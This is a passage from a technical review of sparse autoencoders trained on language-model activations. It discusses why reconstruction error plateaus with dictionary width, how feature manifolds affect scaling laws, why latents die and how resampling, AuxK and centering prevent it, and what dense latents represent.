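They extended these trends to larger dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using a flat line for the nonlinear error and a power law with a floor for the total error. The projected total levelled off above the nonlinear error, so if the trends continue, some linear error would remain even in very wide dictionaries. They suggest that some subspaces are hard to code sparsely, and that adding a small dense component to the autoencoder might capture them.

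### Why the same tokens stay hard

Engels and colleagues also compared the errors of different dictionaries token by token. For every pair of dictionaries on layer 20 of the 9B model with about 60 active latents, they predicted the larger one's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller one's by a single constant. The predictions were good, though they got worse as the difference in size grew. Large dictionaries mostly have trouble reconstructing the same tokens as small ones.

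In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error on each token shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear error stayed mostly the same. This helps explain why the total error does not fall to zero, since a token with a large nonlinear error remains hard to reconstruct at every dictionary size.

How hard a token is to reconstruct also seems to depend more on its activation than on the token's identity. A linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the error, except in the first and last few layers, where it predicted less. In most layers, the token's identity, its number of active latents and the subject model's loss were much worse predictors.

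One possible reason is that some activations contain more features than the number of latents the autoencoder can use at once. An autoencoder limited to 60 active latents cannot fully describe an activation made of 200 features, however many latents it has in total. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and suggested that the residual stream holds more features there. Position can't fully explain the pattern, because Engels and colleagues still found it after leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text.

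### What the nonlinear error might contain

If the nonlinear error consisted of features that the dictionary had not yet learned, a second autoencoder should be able to find them. Engels and colleagues took a dictionary with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new autoencoder on each error. The autoencoder for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. The latents it learned from the nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, measured by how well a language model could predict their activity from a written explanation.

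These differences are in the expected direction but small. Latents trained on pure noise should be much harder to explain than latents trained on missing features, so the nonlinear error probably isn't all noise. Noise could also contribute to either part of the error. A linear map could copy the noise in directions that few features use, because the activation there would be mostly noise, but it couldn't separate the noise from the features in directions that many features use.

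Another possible cause is the encoder, which chooses the active latents in a single step. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the trained writing directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks latents one at a time based on what remains unexplained. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. A better encoder for the same dictionary would therefore not remove the error floor.

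Using information from earlier in the model was slightly more successful. Reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and up to about 10% of the total error. The current layer's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this number is hard to interpret because the error is defined in terms of that reconstruction.

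### How curved features could use up latents

Some of the missing structure may consist of feature manifolds. Michaud and colleagues distinguish two cases, in which new latents go mostly to new features or mostly to common manifolds. Both follow from a model that Ari Brill had developed for neural networks in general. With feature frequencies $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and a loss of $n_i^{-\beta}$ on a feature with $n_i$ latents, training has to minimize

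$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = n$$

At the best division, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. The value of an extra latent on feature $i$ is $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-\beta-1}$. Setting this equal for all features gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

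The dictionary covers features down to the rank at which $n_i$ falls to about one latent. That rank depends on whether $\gamma$ is above or below 1. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ over all ranks is finite, so the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the sum grows without limit, so each feature's share shrinks towards zero.

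The next table applies these formulas to a dictionary of 16.8 million latents, with exponents chosen so that the error falls at the same rate in both columns.

| | Rare features matter most ($\alpha$ = 0.163, $\beta$ = 0.5) | Manifolds matter most ($\alpha$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0.163) |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.78 | 1.29 |
| Share of latents on the most common feature | under 1% | about 25% |
| Features found | about 3.9 million | about 140,000 |
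| Error falls roughly as | $n^{-0.163}$ | $n^{-0.163}$ |

Neither case has a floor, since the loss in the model is a pure power law. But a manifold can produce something close to a floor if its own $\beta$ is very small. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on the surfaces of spheres and measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. OpenAI's exponent for Gaussian noise was 0.04. The scaling curves for a sphere, which is highly structured, and for Gaussian noise would therefore look almost the same.

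### Are real autoencoders covering manifolds?

Michaud and colleagues found mixed evidence on this question. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they activate. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in the other. They take this to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matches one feature. That appears to be a mistake, because frequency in the model falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative. If frequencies kept falling this slowly at all ranks, each token would have infinitely many active features on average. Either the latents don't match the features one to one, or the frequencies fall faster among rarer features.

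They also considered the scaling exponents of language models, based on the speculative view that a model's loss falls as it learns rarer and rarer features. Two published estimates of that exponent, 0.07 and 0.34, are both above the 0.05 measured on spheres, which would put autoencoders in the bad case.

But the spheres are hollow, so every point has the same strength. When strength varied, Michaud and colleagues saw a plateau after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds won't absorb most latents, since features in language models do seem to vary in strength. They found the same behavior with JumpReLU and with ReLU plus an L1 penalty.

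Another test is to look for crowding. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, many of their writing directions would be nearly parallel. In Gemma Scope dictionaries on layer 12 of the 2B model, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one the team examined, that neighbour was always dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. On the image classifier Inception v1, a larger share of latents had near-copies, though the L1 penalty may have allowed duplicates.

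This counts against heavy crowding on curves and simple surfaces, but it is weaker evidence about manifolds with more dimensions. For example, ten thousand latents spread over a sphere in seven dimensions would be more than 15 degrees from their nearest neighbours on average, a cosine similarity below 0.97.

### Why the laws differ between layers

If the shape of activations determines the error floor, layers with different shapes should have different scaling laws. Error does vary with depth in GPT-2 small, where Gao and colleagues found that normalised MSE was lowest in the early layers, rose through most of the network and fell again in the last two. But they fitted their scaling law for GPT-4 at only one layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a law at each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using all 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders for the residual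 stream.

They measured the shape of each layer's activations in four ways. The two that matter most here are intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which an activation can move while staying among the other activations. They estimated it by comparing the distances from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Curvature is how quickly the activations bend away from a flat patch. They fitted one flat patch to 30 neighbours of each activation and another to 200, then measured how much more variance the second patch missed. They measured the shape and the reconstruction error on different texts.

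With 50 active latents, the exponent for width was high in the first layers, fell to a low in the middle layers, and peaked about five sixths of the way through the model. The peak was about 0.15, close to the 0.181 that OpenAI's law gives for the same relative depth in GPT-4. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 88% and 81%.

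Neighbouring layers are so similar that almost any smooth curve would fit well. A flexible function of depth, with no information about shape, accounted for 99% of the variation in both models. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out whole blocks of layers, along with the layers next to them, and predicted their exponents from the rest. Dimension and curvature together still accounted for 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best function of depth accounted for only 18% in the 9B model and did worse than a constant in the 2B model.

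This is good evidence that shape carries information about a layer that the layer's position does not, but it is still a correlation between two smooth profiles in two closely related models. Shape could not predict the part of the exponents that the flexible depth curve left unexplained.

### A floor can look like a slow rate

Most of these exponents come from fits without a floor, which makes them harder to interpret. Suppose the reducible error at each of two layers falls from 0.20 with 16,384 latents to 0.115 with 65,536, a true exponent of 0.4. If the first layer has a floor of 0.1, its total error falls from 0.30 to 0.215, and a fit without a floor gives an exponent of 0.24. If the second has a floor of 0.3, its total error falls from 0.50 to 0.415, and the same fit gives 0.13. The second layer seems to improve about half as fast, although the layers differ only in their floors.

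Something similar seems to happen in Gemma 2 2B. At the three layers where Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor, the exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without the floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with it. In that model, layers with high curvature may therefore differ from the others mainly in how high the floor is, and less in how fast the error above it falls.

In real layers, dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so the team also built 150 artificial manifolds in which they could set the two independently. Each began as a flat sheet of 4 to 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. They left 13 flat and bent the rest with waves of a chosen height. They then trained TopK autoencoders on these manifolds, with 32 active latents out of a total of 256 to 4,096, and applied the same stopping rule to all of them.

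| | Share explained by dimension alone | Share explained by curvature alone |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the error falls with width | 82% | 9% |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% |

These results are for the 113 curved sheets with at least seven dimensions. When a sheet has six or fewer dimensions, 32 active latents can cover both the sheet and the main directions in which it bends. On the flat sheets the error was below 0.00002, as expected, because a flat sheet of 16 dimensions needs at most 16 active latents.

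A rough calculation leads to a similar division. If $n$ latents cover a surface of $m$ dimensions, the distance between neighbours is proportional to $n^{-1/m}$. An autoencoder can reconstruct a point as a blend of the nearest few latents, and the surface bends away from that blend by an amount proportional to the curvature $\kappa$ times the squared distance. The squared error is then proportional to

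$$\kappa^2\, n^{-4/m}$$

Dimension determines the exponent at which the error falls as latents are added, and curvature determines the size of the error. Halving the error takes four times as many latents with 8 dimensions and sixteen times as many with 16.

By this calculation, the error from curvature keeps falling as the number of latents grows. If latents covered the whole surface, one of them would point straight at each activation, and none of this error would remain. Zaher and colleagues argue at one point that some would remain even with infinitely many latents, because any 50 latents span a flat space and the activations lie on a curved one, but that can't be right as stated. Their conclusion more carefully describes a "geometric wall" that extra width reduces only slowly over the sizes anyone can train.

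### How far the Gemma evidence goes

Most Gemma layers have autoencoders of only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model and 16,000 and 131,000 in the 9B model. Two widths are too few to fit both a slope and a floor, so Zaher and colleagues fitted floors at only six layers, three in each model. Within each model, the floors had the same order as the layers' dimension and curvature. This would happen by chance one time in six for one model and one time in 36 for both, so the match is weak evidence at best.

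The procedure may also favor a nonzero error floor. Before fitting, the team removed points where the error rose with width or fell faster at larger widths, since the formula allows neither. They removed only 19 of 212 points, but most were at the two largest widths, which most affect the estimated floor.

A bigger concern is that the wide autoencoders may be undertrained. The Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with a million on 16 billion. If 4 billion was enough for the narrow ones, OpenAI's rule that the tokens needed grow as $n^{0.65}$ implies about 60 billion for the wide ones, nearly four times what they got. Undertraining raises the error of the wide autoencoders, so the curve flattens even if the error has no floor. Engels and colleagues used the same autoencoders, so some of the nonlinear error that stayed constant as width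 grew might have fallen with longer training.

### What each explanation predicts at larger widths

Unfinished training is the easiest explanation to test, because if it is the cause, training on more tokens at the same width should lower the error. It probably contributes to the floors in Gemma. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-4, where Gao and colleagues fitted the joint law to runs that had converged. But they counted a run as converged once its improvement fell below a small tolerance, so latents for rare features could still have been improving slowly.

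Rare features can produce an error floor when the amount of training text is fixed, though they would not do so by themselves if a developer could keep adding both latents and tokens. Suppose a feature must appear $M$ times in training before a latent learns it. Then a dictionary of any width trained on $T$ tokens will not learn features that appear on a fraction of them smaller than $M/T$. If feature frequencies follow the power law in the model of Michaud and colleagues, the error from these unlearned features is proportional to $T^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.163, ten times as many tokens would lower this floor by about 28%.

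| Explanation | Effect of more latents | Effect of more tokens at the same width | What new latents would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | error falls with an exponent near 0.04 | little | hard to explain |
| Curved features | error falls slowly, at a rate that depends on dimension | little once trained | close variants of existing latents |
| Unfinished training | little, or even more error, unless tokens also increase | error falls | poorly trained versions of useful latents |
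| Features too rare to learn | little, unless tokens also increase | error falls if the dictionary has spare latents | specific and seldom active |

The evidence fits a combination of causes better than any single one. Rare features are a natural explanation for the linear error, which shrinks as dictionaries grow. They don't explain the nonlinear error well, since a missing feature should cause mostly linear error. Curved features have somewhat more support than pure noise as an explanation for the nonlinear error. Shape predicts how layers differ, and an autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error finds latents nearly as interpretable as those from the linear error. No experiment has yet shown that particular curved features in a language model account for a particular share of the error.

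A useful next experiment would be to train dictionaries of many widths on a single layer, each until its error stops falling, and then split the error as Engels and colleagues did. If the nonlinear part still stayed constant across widths, unfinished training could not be the cause. Neither Engels and colleagues nor Zaher and colleagues could run this test on a language model, because both used dictionaries that other teams had already trained.

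## Why do some latents never activate, and what prevents it?

Widening a dictionary lowers the error only if the added latents activate, and in very wide dictionaries many never do. Templeton and colleagues found that the share of dead latents rose steeply with width in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Width | Share dead | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
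| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Going from 4 million latents to 34 million made the dictionary eight times as wide but gave only about 4.3 times as many alive latents. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without measures to prevent dead latents, up to 90% of the latents were dead. With such measures, only 7% of the latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

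### How a latent gets stuck

Training changes a weight only if a small change in it would alter the loss. Let $z_i$ be the value of latent *i*, $r_i$ its reading direction, $w_i$ its writing direction and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the reconstruction error. When the latent is active, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,z_i\,e \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i} = -2\,(w_i \cdot e)\,(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})$$

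When a latent is inactive, its encoder and decoder weights receive no gradient. A latent that activates rarely is still updated on the next token that activates it, but a dead latent never activates, so its weights stay the same.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a latent can fail to activate. Its pre-activation may be negative on every token, so the ReLU always sets it to zero. Or, in a TopK autoencoder, its pre-activation may be positive but never among the *k* largest. In either case, the latent can recover only if something else changes, such as the shared offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ or the values of the latents that outrank it.

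Latents are more likely to never activate when the dictionary is wide and sparse. In a TopK autoencoder with 8,192 latents and 64 active, the average latent activates on one token in 128. With 2 million latents and 32 active, as in OpenAI's test on GPT-2 small, it activates on one in 65,536. The latents' encoder directions start out random, and training improves only the latents that happen to score well, so the others can become even less likely to activate. A strong L1 penalty can also push a latent to zero on every token.

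### Dead or merely rare?

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the length of the sample. If it activates on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and independently on each, the chance that it stays inactive for $T$ tokens is about $e^{-fT}$. For the usual sample of 10 million tokens, this gives:

| The latent activates on one token in | Expected activations in the sample | Chance of counting as dead |
|---|---|---|
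| 1 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10 million | 1 | 37% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 90% |

A latent in the last row would activate about 400 times over 40 billion training tokens, but the usual test would nearly always label it dead. This mistake is even more likely with real text, because a rare topic tends to come up many times in one document and then not again for a long time.

Rare latents are most likely to be miscounted as dead in very wide dictionaries. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, the average latent activated fewer than 90 times in 10 million tokens. Some latents are thousands of times more common than others, so some of the 65% counted as dead may just be rare. Counting over a longer sample would show how many.

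Papers also use different cutoffs for dead latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a latent as dead if it activates on fewer than one token in a million, even if it activates occasionally. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted dead latents over only 1 million samples of their artificial data.

They found that BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka autoencoders had more dead latents when limited to about 15 active latents per sample. These latents still activated occasionally, but far less often than the test for dead latents required. The researchers suspect that training had settled into a poor local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. Their data supports this, because even the rarest feature was present in roughly one sample in 2,000, so a latent that hardly ever activated could not have been tracking a rare feature. In a language model,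 where some features really are that rare, activation counts alone aren't enough to distinguish a useful latent from a badly trained one.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

The simplest remedy is to give dead latents new weights. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 by periodically pointing them at whatever the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) sets out one version of this method, called resampling:

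1. Find the latents that have not activated since the last check.
2. For each one, pick a training activation at random and compute its reconstruction error.
3. Scale the error to unit length and make it the latent's new writing direction.
4. Use the same direction, at a tenth of the length, for reading, and set the latent's bias to zero.

In the five-latent example of the first section, the activation was (2, −0.5, −1) and the error was (0, 0.16, −0.12). Scaled to unit length, the error is (0, 0.8, −0.6). This unit vector becomes the resampled latent's writing direction, and its reading direction is the same vector at a tenth of the length, so the latent's value is 0.1 × (−0.4 + 0.6) = 0.02. Adding 0.02 times the writing direction to the reconstruction lowers the squared error from 0.04 to 0.032. The improvement is small, but the latent is now active and can learn. A TopK autoencoder with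 *k* = 2 would still leave it out, because the other two active latents have larger values, 2 and 1.1.

Implementations of resampling differ. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the activation with the largest error in the batch instead of a random one, and turns resampling off when more than 80% of latents are dead. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run when they trained ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small for comparison, and the ReLU autoencoders had no more dead latents than their TopK autoencoders. The drawbacks of resampling are that it changes the dictionary abruptly and needs a schedule. Resampling late leaves the new latents little time to learn, but if resampling stops early, latents that die afterwards are not resampled.

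Researchers at Anthropic later replaced these jumps with a method called ghost gradients. At each step, the method builds a second reconstruction from the dead latents alone and compares it with the error left by the main one. The resulting gradient gradually moves the dead latents towards what the dictionary is missing.

### OpenAI's recipe

Gao and colleagues combined two measures. They started each latent with its reading direction parallel to its writing direction, so the encoder began as the transpose of the decoder, apart from a scaling factor. Training could then change the two directions separately.

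This probably helps because a latent is then useful from the start. If a latent reads and writes along the same direction and activates on $x$, that direction has a positive dot product with $x$, so a small contribution moves the reconstruction closer to $x$. If the read and write directions are unrelated, the contribution is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it, and training pushes down the values of many latents before they have learned anything. Starting with matched directions also substantially lowered the final error.

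The other measure is an extra loss term, AuxK, which resembles ghost gradients. During training, the program flags any latent that has not activated for 10 million tokens. On each token it takes the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses these to build an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the main reconstruction's error $e$. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

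AuxK adds about 10% to the compute, because the program has already calculated every latent's pre-activation for the main reconstruction. The team set the number of latents in the extra term to a power of two near half the width of the residual stream, and found that training was not very sensitive to this number or to the term's weight of 1/32. At large scale the term occasionally produced invalid numbers, so they set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

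On GPT-2 small, AuxK and the matched start together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. The number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally declined. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had not converged when training stopped, so its 7% share of dead latents might have fallen further.

AuxK may also treat rare latents as dead. A latent for an obscure town could go 10 million tokens without activating, and AuxK would then start training it to reconstruct errors that have nothing to do with the town.

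Later researchers have adapted the extra loss term. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) treats the main error as a fixed target, so the extra term does not directly train the active latents. No run had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at the recorded checkpoints. For Matryoshka autoencoders, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso computed a separate term for each nested part of the dictionary, because the first 128 latents alone leave a much larger error than the whole dictionary does. This left fewer dead latents but did not eliminate them.

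Dead latents are also common in much narrower dictionaries. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that without AuxK, 61% to 83% of 16,384 latents were dead at three layers of Qwen3-8B after 50 million training tokens. Scoring latents by the cosine similarity between the activation and the reading direction, instead of their dot product, reduced this to 28% to 72%. With AuxK, almost no latents were dead under either score, even at a width of 65,536.

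Dead latents can also be prevented without AuxK. Gemma Scope had no separate loss for them, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Lieberum and colleagues instead combined matched initialization with gradually increasing the learning rate and the sparsity penalty. In *SynthSAEBench*, ordinary L1 autoencoders had no trouble with dead latents as long as the penalty rose gradually. Starting with a weak penalty probably gives latents time to find a useful direction before activation is heavily penalized.

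### When the activations are off-center

These remedies treat dead latents as a training problem, but Simon and colleagues found that for some models most latents are dead before training begins. They trained autoencoders with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Some autoencoders had almost no dead latents, while in others more than 95% of latents were dead.

The cause they identified is an activation vector whose average is far from zero. Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose reading direction has a component of 0.01 along that coordinate gets 10 added to its pre-activation every time, so it is always active. A latent with a component of −0.01 gets −10 and never activates. In general, if $\mu$ is the mean activation and the offset starts at zero, the pre-activation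 splits into a constant and a varying part:

$$r_i \cdot x = r_i \cdot \mu + r_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The balance between the two depends on $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. Simon and colleagues derive the share of latents in a TopK autoencoder that are dead at the start, which for large $\gamma$ is approximately

$$\Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

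Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value, $t_k$ is the cutoff for the top *k* out of *n*, and $C$ is roughly the largest deviation expected in the sample, in standard deviations (about 5.2 for 10 million tokens). With $\gamma$ = 5, the formula gives 92% dead latents when 64 of 8,192 are active, and 99.9% when 32 of 2 million are active. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of latents that TopK excluded was 0.89.

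Training can revive dead latents, but sometimes very slowly. In experiments on artificial activations, latents that TopK had excluded came back within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant latents shrank. Latents with negative pre-activations could come back only as the offset learned the mean. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK could not speed this up, because it also applies a ReLU and so gives no gradient to a latent with a negative pre-activation.

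Starting the offset at the center of the data prevents latents from dying. In the middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of latents died without any preventive measure, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with a centered start.

A mean far from zero can't explain why 90% of OpenAI's latents were dead. GPT-2's activations have a $\gamma$ below 1, and Gao and colleagues initialized the offset at the geometric median of the data. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried. The greater width and sparsity of OpenAI's dictionary, and encoder directions unrelated to the decoder's, are more plausible causes. Anthropic's encoder for Claude 3 Sonnet did not subtract an offset, so a mean far from zero may have contributed to its 65% dead latents, but the measurements of Claude needed to check this are not public.

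### When the activations fill only part of the space

Centering does not help if the activations vary along only a few directions. A random reading direction then lies mostly outside the space the activations occupy, and the latents that happen to align best with that space take most of the places in the top *k*. In an extreme case, the genomic model Evo1, four of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and about 58% of latents were still dead after centering and training. Simon and colleagues removed the problem by whitening the data, which rescales the principal components to equal variance.

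A milder form occurs in language models. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used effective rank to measure how evenly activations spread over the available directions. Effective rank equals the number of dimensions if all directions are equally strong, and falls as a few come to dominate. It was about 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs, and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Llama Scope autoencoders had more dead latents when they were trained on activations with a lower effective rank.

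Their remedy is to start every latent inside the part of the space that the activations use:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of a sample of activations.
2. Keep the strongest directions, up to a number chosen in advance.
3. Project the random writing directions onto the space they span.
4. Copy the result to the encoder as its transpose.

This initialization still left many latents dead in an autoencoder with a million latents on an attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Adam updates each weight using a running average of past gradients, so a latent's weights keep changing for a while after it stops activating. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to SparseAdam, a variant that updates only the weights whose current gradient is not zero. Together, the two changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

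Wang and colleagues have not established how low effective rank produces dead latents, and they report only marginal gains where activations fill most of the space. The largest dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4 were trained on the residual stream, so the projection might have done little for them. The change of optimizer, however, does not depend on effective rank.

### What a count of dead latents implies

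Dead latents waste compute, and a dictionary that has them can represent less than its width implies. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, about two thirds of the encoder's computation was going to dead latents by the end of training.

However, a dictionary can have many dead latents even when the subject model has more features for it to learn. Anthropic's dictionary with 4 million latents had about 1.5 million dead ones, yet the largest dictionary had 9 million more alive latents. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3,000 of 65,536 latents were alive without AuxK, while nearly all were alive with it.

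A low count of dead latents also doesn't show that training succeeded. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes autoencoders with only about 1% dead latents, even though their encoders were frozen at random values throughout training and so never learned which inputs should activate each latent.

### Are revived latents any good?

Wang and colleagues compared several methods by their reconstruction error at a given number of alive latents, and AuxK had the highest error. They conclude that the latents AuxK revives add little to the reconstruction. These latents may still be interpretable, because a latent for a rare feature hardly affects the average error, however clear its meaning.

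Preventing dead latents from the start has better support. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts each autoencoder for the protein model ESM3 captured with at least one latent. With 2,048 latents, centering the data raised the number from 61 to 100. An uncentered autoencoder with 8,192 latents captured only 73. The centered autoencoders also had about twice as many latents whose strongest inputs scored above 0.5 for similarity to one another. But most of these latents were never dead, and ESM3 is a protein model, so the result is weak evidence about latents that AuxK revives in a language model.

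Having more alive latents may not be enough to capture rare features. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, baseline autoencoders were modified to prevent inactive latents, in some cases by resampling, but they still identified rare features less well than the paper's proposed method. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, autoencoders that used the cosine score did 14.6% better at sparse probing than those that didn't, although all of them had at least 99% of their latents alive and nearly equal reconstruction.

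A direct test would record which latents died and were revived, and compare their interpretability with that of latents that never died but activate about as often. It would also need a random baseline, because a revived latent could score well without having learned what to respond to. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, roughly 30% of the latents with frozen random encoders scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

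## What do latents that activate on many tokens represent?

Some latents have the opposite problem to dead ones and activate on a tenth, a third or even half of all tokens. A latent's density is the share of tokens on which its value is above zero. Measuring it takes far less text than checking for dead latents, because a latent with a density of 10% activates about a thousand times in 10,000 tokens. The densities of all latents add up to L0. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 80, the average density is about 0.5%, so a latent with a density of 40% is active about 80 times as often as the average one.

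Dense latents don't fit well with the aim of a sparse autoencoder, which is to break each activation into a few specific parts. People who look at random examples of text that activates a dense latent often can't see what the examples have in common. The latent may come from a fault in training, in which case a better training method should remove it. But it may also track something the language model needs on almost every token, such as the token's position in the text. Removing the latent would then hide part of what the model computes.

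### Recurring latents in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues looked at the densest latents in many autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, which they had trained with different widths and settings. The same few kept appearing:

| What the latent responds to most strongly | Share of tokens on which it is active |
|---|---|
| Positions late in the text | about 40% |
| Positions early in the text, except the first token | about 35% |
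| The first token | about 30% |
| Repetitive text, such as lists of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves | about 20% |

These latents recur so reliably that they are unlikely to be accidents of training, but most of their activations are hard to explain. The autoencoders were trained on 64-token stretches of text, so first tokens make up only 1.6% of the data, and about 95% of the first-token latent's activations must be on other tokens. Its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on first tokens and much smaller elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suspect that the small values are interference from other features whose directions overlap slightly with the first-token direction. Similarly, only the strongest activations of the repetition latent are clearly about repetition.

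Many of the ten densest latents also had a counterpart whose writing direction pointed almost exactly the other way. The less dense latent of each pair seemed to have no meaning of its own. Gao and colleagues guessed that this was an optimization failure, in which one latent cancels unwanted activations of the other.

### When most of the dictionary becomes dense

A different problem appears when *k* gets close to the number of dimensions. On GPT-2 small, the trivial dictionary from the first section, which has two latents for each coordinate, would need 768 active latents per token, and each of its 1,536 latents would be active about half the time. If *k* is 512, the autoencoder can still keep each token's 512 largest coordinates, which gives a good reconstruction without finding any specific features.

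Gao and colleagues checked for solutions of this kind by measuring the average density of the 768 densest latents in each dictionary. Many latents became dense from about *k* = 256, and the effect was much stronger at *k* = 512. This is also where their scaling trends bend. The latents were harder to interpret, and removing one changed the model's predictions for more than just a few words.

One of their measures of interpretability did not detect the problem. It tests whether simple patterns of tokens can predict when a latent is active, and a dictionary with 2,048 latents and *k* = 512 scored well on it. The average latent in that dictionary is active on a quarter of all tokens, and many are active far more often. For those many, predicting that the latent is always active will usually be correct.

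### Does density come from the activations?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether the training method or the data produces dense latents. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. The test used the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and had three steps:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
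2. Remove that subspace from every activation.
3. Train a new autoencoder on what remains.

The new autoencoder had almost no dense latents, though it should have had about as many as the old one if training produced them whatever the data. As a control, the team removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of latents that were not dense, and the new autoencoder still learned many dense latents. The results were the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents stopped changing within about 100,000 training steps.

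This is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but weaker evidence that the latents mean anything. The dense directions probably carry much more variance than the control directions, and an autoencoder might assign dense latents to any direction with enough variance. Sun and colleagues partly answered this by comparing dense latents with the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In most layers, one pair of latents reconstructed most of the first component, but few other dense latents had much of their length in the space spanned by the top five components.

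### Why dense latents come in pairs

Sun and colleagues also found that most dense latents have an opposite. They gave each latent *i* the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(r_i, r_j)\,\cos(w_i, w_j)$$

where $r_i$ is its reading direction and $w_i$ its writing direction. If another latent has nearly opposite reading and writing directions, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but the team found no such pairs.) Most latents with a density above 30% scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with both TopK and JumpReLU.

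An autoencoder may learn such pairs because a latent's value can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions from its average needs two latents. For example, if a model represents position as a number from −3 at the start of a text to 3 at the end, one latent can cover the negative half and the other the positive half. OpenAI's latents for early and late positions look like such a pair.

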